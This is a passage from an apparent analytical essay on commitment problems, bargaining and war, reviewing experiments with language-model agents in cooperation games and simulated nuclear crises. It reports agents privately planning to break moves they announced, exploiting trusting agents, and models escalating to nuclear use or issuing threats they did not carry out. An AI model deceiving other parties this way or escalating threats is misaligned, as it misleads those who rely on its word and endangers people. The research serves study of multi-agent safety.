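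B could also limit its own growth. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, B would offer A 0.55 in the second period out of self-interest, and A would get 1.55 from peace without B having to promise anything about the division. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as this kind of self-limitation. A great power that gained territory would let its rivals make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it.

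Alternatively, B's government could delegate the second division to an AI agent with fixed instructions, but A would then have to know what the agent was going to do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems built by present methods probably wouldn't be transparent to each other, however capable they were. People, for example, have far larger brains than the worm *C. elegans*, but still can't explain most of what its 302-neuron nervous system does. A system could also secretly arrange something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection, and inspecting the system might not reveal it. The essay considers a jointly built arbitrator, much more capable than the parties, that would judge whether their intentions were honest, but running it might cost more than the deals were worth. Simple automatic mechanisms avoid much of this trouble because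 the other side can tell what they will do without having to interpret an AI's intentions.

### Showing a secret without giving it away

The ability to make commitments may also help prevent wars caused by private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 offers to split a territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and country 2 fights if its army is strong.

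Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its strength. But they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could gain from a sneak attack there. Without the inspection, country 1 wouldn't risk such an attack, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

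Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses information depending on what the other side's device will do. Country 2's device would open the bases only to a country whose own device was set to make the agreed offer and not exploit the weak point. With several countries, those using the agreed devices would share their secrets with each other. They would punish any country that used a different device and withhold their secrets from it. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure for itself under that punishment.

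These outcomes include all the fully efficient ones that meet this test, but also many wasteful or lopsided ones, and the theorem doesn't predict which the parties would choose. Peace in this scheme also depends on a threat to punish. The model further assumes that nobody can disclose false information, and Di Giovanni and Clifton say that the systems of the time lacked the abilities it requires.

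A different approach is to let an inspector see everything and then forget it. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine two countries that send generals to inspect each other's bases, settle their dispute based on what the generals found, and then erase the generals' memories so that neither side can use the other's secrets. Human generals can't forget on demand, but AI agents running on trusted hardware might be able to.

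*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out a commercial version. An inventor won't describe an idea to an investor who could steal it, and the investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it. Each sends an AI agent into a secure environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets paid; otherwise, the environment deletes everything.

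Such environments are not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted secrets from trusted hardware by observing its timing and memory use. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among chips from several providers, so that a number of them would have to collude to steal it. They calculate that even then, the secret is safe only if its value is below a certain limit, which depends on how likely the providers are to be caught and how much they would lose. An invention's value may be below that limit, but a secret that could decide a war might be worth more than any penalty a chip company could pay.

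The agents must also recognise when it is safe to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and had another model score how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when it claimed that the environment was secure. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed check cut it to 0.09. Seven models disclosed more after a passed check and three disclosed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by 0.53. So the models reacted consistently to signs of danger, but not to proof of safety, which gives the arrangement its value. Both the secure environment and the check were fictional, so the test measured only how the models responded to being told about them.

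Forgetting also does not solve the commitment problem. Two countries with perfect knowledge of each other's strength could still be in the same situation as A and B. The terms of an agreement would also reveal some information, since a generous offer suggests that the inspector saw a strong army.

### Who can switch the device off

A device that binds B has to work in the second period, when B has become the stronger side. If the device runs on B's territory, B's government can shut it down, seize the computers or arrest the operators. Moving the device abroad helps only if the host country can resist pressure from B, and a country that strong could perhaps have guaranteed the treaty without AI.

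The device has to cover war as well as bargaining. If A is promised 0.8 each period, B gets 0.2 in the second period, but attacking A then would be worth 0.6 to B. A program that only divided revenue would fail as soon as B sent its army. A deposit that B could not reach would work better, provided B also lost it by attacking.

Someone also has to establish whether B has complied, which is fairly easy if the agreement concerns a border or a payment. It is much harder if B has promised restraint in its foreign policy, because the parties may disagree about what counts as restraint, and an automatic penalty needs a definite fact to trigger it.

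A commitment device between governments would not prevent every war. Powell describes a faction in power that expects to lose office if it accepts a settlement and to keep it if it fights and wins. This faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would gain from peace. To prevent this, the rival faction at home would have to make it a credible promise about how the two would share the gains from peace.

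### How strong the evidence is

Fearon uses the outbreak of the First World War to illustrate the preventive motive. In 1914 German leaders believed that Russian military power was growing dangerously. A stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to commit to restraint there to avoid an attack. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Even if someone could have monitored it, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat bolder Russian policy once Russia was stronger.

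However, Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the war by itself. Early in the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war if Russia refused. The advantage of striking first explains even less. It became a concern only late in the crisis, and the powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July. Fearon suggests that this advantage narrowed the range of stable agreements and so made other problems harder to solve.

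Cases like this are difficult to use as evidence because the theory concerns a deal that nobody proposed. Russia may have made no offer because it couldn't credibly promise to restrain itself, as Fearon's explanation holds, or because it didn't want to, in which case no commitment device would have helped. Historians still disagree about whether Germany wanted the war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals often avoid war even when they can't trust each other's promises, so which disputes end in war remains largely a matter of chance.

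Laboratory experiments can at least control how power shifts. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 people from a pool of students play a version of Fearon's game for money. One player made offers, which the other could accept or reject by forcing a costly lottery for the whole stake. The first player's chance of winning the lottery rose from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first round, while the other's declined. The game continued after each round with probability 0.7 for half the participants and 0.3 for the rest. The theory predicted that every declining player in the first group would reject the first offer, and it predicted no rejections in the second group.

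Once the players had some experience, they rejected 63% of first-round offers in the game with the longer future and 51% in the game with the shorter one (p = 0.08, one-tailed). The gap was wider and clearer for offers of at least half the stake, at 61% and 45%. The direction of these differences supports the theory, but players chose the costly lottery about half the time even where the theory predicted peace, so most of the fighting had some other cause. Low offers may have contributed, since they averaged 0.63 in the game with the shorter future, when the theory predicted 0.73.

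Tingley varied how much the future mattered, but never gave the stronger player a way to make a binding promise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that commitment problems can cause war, but does not test whether binding promises would prevent it. Researchers have since begun to test such promises with AI agents.

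## What AI agents do when agreements are enforced

To judge what binding promises add, we need to know how AI agents behave without them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played six games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its real move in private. Agents gave up nothing by announcing a move and did not have to follow through. Each group played ten rounds, and after each round the agents saw what everyone had announced and done. The table shows the share of moves that differed from the announcement when all five agents ran on the same model.

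| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Visiting a bar that may be crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering at one's own cost | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Paying into a common pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint work limited by the laziest member | 15% | 0% | 25% |

None of the models is consistently honest or dishonest. Where breaches were most common, more than 90% of them already appeared in the agents' private plans, so the agents seldom decided to breach at the last moment.

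Agents can cooperate even when they often break their announcements. In the restaurant game, ordering the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that increase. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents mostly announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2. The Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got 2.99 on average.

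Honesty also does not guarantee cooperation. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, but their final payoff was 5.03. Each agent would have gotten 5 if nobody had contributed and 7.5 if everybody had contributed fully. The agents had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing. The Claude agents became more honest and somewhat more cooperative, finishing with a payoff of 6.07.

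Agents that trusted announcements did badly among agents that didn't. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 in the restaurant game, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues attribute it to Llama treating the other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

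### Messages that bind nobody

Other experiments suggest that nonbinding communication can help. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked a peaceful partner and worst if it was attacked while peaceful. Both did better under lasting peace than if they attacked each other. Attacks ended 65% of the games without communication and 42.5% of the games where agents could post public messages.

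The effect varied widely by model. The share of games ending in an attack fell from 75% to 30% for GPT-5 Mini and from 90% to 50% for Google's Gemini, but only from 95% to 90% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in either version.

Chupilkin credits the improvement to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing of the attacks makes this doubtful. Nearly all of them came in the first period, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second. First-period attacks fell from 51 to 33 in 80 games, which accounts for the whole difference, so the agents that held back had not yet received any assurance. Perhaps they expected communication to make peace last, or writing a friendly message made them less likely to attack.

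Messages also did little to protect agents that chose peace. The number of games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which one side attacked a peaceful partner rose from 25 to 27.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a different benefit from messages in four small open-weight models. The agents switched moves between rounds 64% of the time without messages, but only 19% with them. Mutual cooperation and average payoffs also rose. But without messages, two of the models had mostly alternated between their two moves regardless of the incentives. Much of the improvement came from ending this alternation, which stronger models may not show.

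### Enforcing agreements in CoopEval

Early experiments with contracts between AI agents, such as *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), used agents trained by trial and error for a particular game. In these experiments, the contract's form was fixed and the agents bargained only over a number in it. Such agents also have to be built for one kind of device, which makes it hard to compare devices fairly. Language models can read the rules of any device and write their own terms.

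In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several devices on the same games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximize its own points and matched the models in every possible combination.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as earlier, and three other games in which self-interest leads to a result that is worse for everyone:

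- In the Public Goods game, three players can each pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what they put in.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge 2.

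Four kinds of mechanism could support cooperation. The first was repetition, in which the same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. The second was reputation, in which players met new partners each round and saw records of those partners' past play. A simple record covered the partner's own recent games, and a fuller one added the histories of the partner's earlier partners. The third was a mediator, a program that chose moves for the players who delegated to it. The fourth was a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did.

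To make a contract, each agent first proposes a payment for every possible move. A positive number means that whoever makes the move collects that many points from the others, and a negative number means that they pay. The agents then vote for as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties settled at random, but it takes effect only if every agent signs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting now gives 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting gives 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, as it would be with any payment above 1.

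Agents proposed and voted on mediators in the same way. A well-designed mediator cooperates when every agent has delegated to it and defects on behalf of any agent that delegates alone, so an agent that delegates can't be exploited.

### How much of the gain the agents recovered

Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale from 0%, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

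| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple records | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The agents that cooperated under the mechanisms mostly gave self-interest as their reason, so the mechanisms didn't depend on the agents caring about each other.

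In theory, every mechanism in the table can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Contracts left the agents with the easiest final decision, because cooperating was plainly the best move under a good contract. In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating the best move, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts.

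Contracts can also be too complicated. In the Stag Hunt, players do best by cooperating as long as they expect the others to cooperate. Repetition and mediators led nearly all the models to the better outcome, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to reach it when they had contracts.

The weak results for reputation matter because proposals to give AI agents lasting identities rely on reputation, and a public record is of little use if agents don't reward good conduct. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Fuller records seemed to do more harm than good, although the margins of error for the versions with and without them overlap.

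The right-hand column is calculated, without running further games. The calculation starts with equal shares of each model and repeatedly increases the share of those that score well against the current mix, as if users were switching to better agents. This drives out the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, it mostly drives out the models that use them badly. That is an encouraging result for competition between agents, but the calculation assumes each model's behaviour stays fixed. Real users could also retrain their agents to write contracts that exploit others.

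### Who received the gains

Under contracts, the results vary widely around the averages. The table below puts each model's payoffs on the same scale, where 0% is what the model would have received if everyone had defected and 100% is what it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Scores can be negative or above 100%.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
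|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 100% | 128% | 111% | 116% | 114% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 100% | 121% | 93% | 108% | 105% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 99% | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 155% | 48% | 36% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | −31% | 84% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 52% | 10% | 56% | 45% |

Claude's low average comes entirely from the Public Goods game. The group recovered 88% of the possible gain there, but Qwen and the two Gemini versions received more than they would have under full cooperation, while Claude scored below 0%. Claude would have done better by refusing every contract and contributing nothing, which guarantees an agent at least 0% in this game. It ended up with less even though no contract could take effect without its signature.

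Tewolde and colleagues explain only that Claude is sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and that the problem usually fades once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defect, become rarer. Chance may also explain much of the result. They ran each combination of models three times, and Claude's score in this game varied so much that one disastrous run could account for the result.

Gemini's advantage is more consistent, since the version without reasoning matched or beat the fully cooperative payoff in all four games. An agent can get that much by collecting payments under a contract or by defecting against a partner that cooperates, and the averages don't show which happened. In either case, requiring everyone's consent did not ensure an even split. Haupt and colleagues had already pointed to this problem in their work on trained agents. As Tewolde and colleagues note, some forms of contract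 rule out wasteful outcomes in theory but can divide the gains very unevenly.

### What the games leave out

These experiments show that agents can use commitment devices to cooperate. They provide little evidence about whether agents would also use them to coerce, because the games offer almost no opportunity to do so. In all four of CoopEval's main games, a player who rejects every agreement and defects always gets at least as much as it would if everyone defected, so no threat could leave it worse off than having no deal.

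The mechanisms are just as restrictive, because no agent can bind itself alone. A contract needs every signature, and a mediator acts only for those who delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues excluded one-sided commitment to a move because it doesn't remove the temptation to defect in these dilemmas, but that kind of commitment wins in Chicken. An agent also can't bind itself to reject every contract except its own, which would be a powerful way to claim most of the gains.

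A later paper, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), uses CoopEval's mediators in a simulated marketplace and adds contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach, twice the value of one traded unit. A penalty that large could make many threats credible, but the contracts cover only the delivery of goods, and both parties have to sign.

Enforcement in CoopEval also always works and uses no resources, and agents can lose only points, so the experiments can't show whether agents would honour or enforce a deal when breaking it might decide a war. In simulated nuclear and financial crises, models at least have to imagine a disaster.

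The scores also don't measure effects on people outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, "full cooperation" means that two sellers both charge the highest price instead of competing. In a real market, some of the gain that contracts recovered for the sellers would have come from customers paying more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support this kind of collusion.

Unequal bargaining power has since received more attention. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. An agent gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. On half of the 80 boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. On these boards, a chip worth 5 points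 to Red can be worth as much as 75 to Blue, which gives Red a very strong bargaining position.

The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did poorly on these unequal boards. Wyse and colleagues then let the models negotiate contracts before play. Some contracts transferred chips automatically when a player reached a named square, some were written in ordinary language for another model to interpret, and others divided points at the end. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

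Even here, the rules limited what the stronger side could do. In contracts that shared points, a player could promise at most 20, so Red could not use one to take most of Blue's winnings. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, so a skilled negotiator never met a weak one. If the talks failed, Red could only refuse to help, which left Blue where it would have been without negotiation.

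## Brinkmanship and automated threats

In those games, an agent whose talks failed was no worse off than if it had never negotiated, but failed talks in a nuclear crisis can destroy both sides. These stakes make commitment more tempting and more dangerous. The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear threat decades before language models existed.

### A threat too costly to believe

Suppose a government wants a concession worth 10 from a rival, and its only means of pressure is to threaten a nuclear war in which each side would lose 1,000. If the rival refuses, the government can drop the demand and get 0, or start the war and lose 1,000. It will drop the demand, and the rival knows this. A bond could make the threat believable in the earlier extortion example, but here the bond would have to exceed 1,000.

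Announcing that one *might* start a war doesn't make a threat much more credible. Schelling points out that leaders who keep the choice open admit that they aren't committed, so the rival only has to guess what they will prefer when the time comes. His answer is to put the outcome partly beyond the threatener's control, which he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government might put its forces on alert or send an armoured column towards a blockaded city. A nuclear war could then begin without anyone deciding to start it, through a false alarm or a panicking officer, even if both governments try to prevent it.

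If the government expects the rival to give in after a risk r of war, running that risk is worthwhile when 10(1 − r) − 1,000r is positive, which means r is below 10/1,010, or 1 in 101. A government that would never choose the war may therefore accept a 1-in-150 chance of it for the same stake. If the rival would lose only 5 by conceding, it does better to concede once the risk exceeds 5/1,000, or 1 in 200. Threatening any risk between 1 in 200 and 1 in 101 will then work, because the government is willing to run it and the rival would rather concede.

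The risk has to come in small amounts. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a crash becomes a real possibility, and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no threat to make. Schelling therefore compares brinkmanship to being roped to an adversary on a slope that gets steeper, where either may slip despite their best efforts. Someone at the edge of a cliff who can decide whether to jump is less frightening to the person roped to them.

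### Who tolerates more risk

Robert Powell turned this idea into a series of formal models in the late 1980s. In these models, a state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail. If W is its payoff from winning, S its payoff from submitting and D its payoff from disaster, then

resolve = (W − S) / (W − D).

In the example, the government's resolve is just under 1% and the rival's is 0.5%. If both knew these numbers, the rival would give in at once, without any risk to either side. In Powell's account, crises arise because neither side knows how resolute the other is. Each raises the risk a little more, hoping the other will quit. Sometimes the less resolute side wins because its opponent overestimates its resolve, and sometimes the disaster happens before either side quits.

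A state that would suffer less from the disaster has an advantage in this contest. If war cost the government 500 instead of 1,000, its resolve would double to about 2%. An AI agent that counted the war as a loss of only 10 would run a risk of up to 50% for the same concession, so it might negotiate very successfully until one of those risks led to war.

The total risk can also grow beyond what either side would have accepted at the start. At 0.1% a week, one more week adds an expected loss of about 1 to each side, which seems small to a government that expects its rival to give in soon. After twenty such weeks, the two sides have run a combined risk of about 2% over a stake that justified less than 1%. Surviving those weeks does not show that the danger was small. As Schelling says, a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next is safe.

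### What a machine changes

Schelling's purest example of brinkmanship is a small black box containing a roulette wheel, which has a known chance each day of setting off total war. A government shows its rival that the box will keep running until the rival meets the government's demands, and that nobody can stop it before then. Schelling suggests that this may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because a rival has less reason to hold out if it can't hope to make the government back down. But the daily chance must be small, since the box may start a war while the rival is still complying.

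A doomsday machine takes the threat further because it is certain to retaliate if the rival crosses a line. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain that such a machine is appealing because a computer would launch even when doing so was irrational or ruinous, unless programmers built in such concerns. That removes the doubt that protected the rival in the first example. The government could now back a demand worth 10 with the threat of a war that would mean a loss of 1,000, and do the same for many other small demands.

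A doomsday machine also prevents its owner from calling off the attack. Schelling notes that a rival may be unable to comply with a threat, perhaps because an ally has acted without permission or an advance has gone too far to halt. A government that had created a 1-in-20 risk of war would then still have 19 chances in 20 of avoiding it, while a doomsday machine would make the war certain. An override would let the government stop the machine, but a rival who knew about the override would again wonder whether the government would use it.

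### Perimeter

The best-known real system of this kind is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semi-autonomous. Once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

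As described above, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a person, though in popular legend it would have launched the missiles without any human help. Schwartz and Horowitz blur this difference when they cite it as a precedent for automated launch. Most of what the public knows about the system comes from former Soviet officers and designers, and it is much less certain how much discretion the official in the bunker had, or how Russia has changed the system since.

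Perimeter was also a poor threat in Schelling's sense, because a threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. Some people who worked on it have said it was also meant to reassure Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if an attack killed them had less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning. A machine that retaliates only after a confirmed explosion could therefore make a mistaken war less likely.

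### The price of false alarms

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have acted on that signal because it required both an explosion and a lost communications link, but a machine connected directly to the early-warning system might have launched.

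If such a machine would launch by mistake once in a thousand years on average, and a war means a loss of 1,000 to each side, the owner's expected loss is 1 a year. Ten years of operation would therefore cancel out a concession worth 10. The rival faces the same expected loss without having agreed to it. If both sides have such a machine, an error in either starts the war, so the yearly risk roughly doubles to 0.2%.

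The owner may still benefit if the machine prevents enough deliberate attacks. If a mistaken war and a deliberate one would be equally bad, the machine has to lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Nobody can estimate either number well, because there is almost no real data on nuclear war to test the machine with.

Assuming a constant error rate is probably too generous as well. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and this bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. Such errors are most likely when tension is already high, which is also when a government would be most tempted to switch on an automatic threat.

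### Whether people believe automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning at first doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning. Either he keeps control of the launch, or an AI system will launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack.

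In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20% with automation and 10.9% without it.

The wording may have exaggerated these differences, because one sentence stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

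The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 British members of Parliament, each of whom saw all three versions.

| Average answer from MPs | No explicit nuclear threat | Putin decides | AI launches automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

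The MPs found the automated threat about as credible as the human one, and the gap of about half a percentage point could easily be chance. But they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.01). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine they couldn't bargain with, or may have thought that automation would give them a better excuse for backing down. If either explanation is right, automation can make a threat more effective without making it more believable.

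These experiments probably overstate what a government could achieve. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy without revealing how to disable the machine. In the first experiment, explicit threats also disadvantaged Russia by making the public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

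### The case that credible threats keep the peace

Defenders of deterrence would say that the discussion so far covers the danger of threats but omits the wars they prevent. A deterrent threat that works is never carried out. The Cold War did not become a third world war, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies finding that nuclear-armed states go to war less often and that crises involving them are more likely to end without violence. Other researchers dispute those statistics. In the earlier example of a rising power, the declining side's ability to commit to a later war could also remove its reason to attack immediately.

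This is a strong argument for some chance of retaliation, but a weaker one for certain retaliation. An attacker that would gain 10, but lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated, will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 1 in 101. Raising the chance from 50% to 100% does not deter such an attacker any further, and the machine that makes retaliation certain may misfire. Automation helps most when an attacker could hope to kill everyone able to order a response, which is the problem Perimeter addressed. It may also help when the attacker expects to gain a lot. If the gain were 500 and the possible loss stayed the same, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed one in three.

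The argument is also better suited to defending what one has than to taking something new. Schelling notes that a deterrent threat can be passive. A driver who parks across the road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. Someone who wants the parked car moved has to start something dangerous and keep it up until the parked driver gives way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, find little evidence that nuclear weapons have been useful beyond self-defence, because threats to use them for conquest are so hard to believe. If that is why such threats fail, a device that made them believable would remove one of the main obstacles to nuclear blackmail.

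The two uses can be hard to separate in practice. Russia's threat over Estonia protects a conquest, but it looks like deterrence because Russia demands only that NATO not act.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Once a side reached the nuclear options, each of its actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and only that side knew that it was an accident.

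Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcements to strikes, and after 27% of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the figures don't establish this because the other 73% includes opponents that carried on at the same level. There is also no comparison with similar moments without a threat. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the low success rate mostly reflects threats from a model that its opponents had learned to discount.

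Payne also challenges deterrence theory by arguing that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, based on the three games in which a model played itself.

| Pairing | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

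One highly credible pair's game ended quickly and violently. The other's ran to the 40-turn limit without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The pair with low credibility turned to nuclear weapons fastest. These three games point in different directions and are too few to settle the question. They better fit Payne's narrower observation that it matters what a player is credible *for*. In games without a deadline, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games against the other models, but won six of eight games with a deadline, when it became willing to use nuclear weapons.

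The rules encouraged this. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings warned that backing down would look weak, and one said that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, so it is not very surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions. A player could also win by launching an all-out nuclear strike, unless the other side launched one in the same turn. The simulation therefore left out much of the loss of 1,000 that makes real leaders hesitate, which gave its players some reason to act like the agent that counts a war as a loss of only 10.

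The simulation also could not count the crises that credible threats prevent, because every game began with a crisis and a designated aggressor. It does illustrate Schelling's slope well. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice without choosing it, because the accident rule escalated the actions it had chosen, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other.

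### A benchmark without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., August 2026) is a much larger test with a simpler design. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list, without an opponent or a score. They answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

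Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They threatened nuclear force far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. In Payne's games, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of games. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to escalate and the model versions partly differ. The models were willing to make threats in both tests, but the gap in nuclear use still suggests that much of the use in Payne's games came from the games' rules and the pressure of a long contest.

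The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that relied on such advice would unintentionally leave something to chance. Its rival could not treat the resulting risk as a calculated threat and might not know about it.

Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so the results can't show whether the models threaten more readily than people would. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

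### Rules on human control

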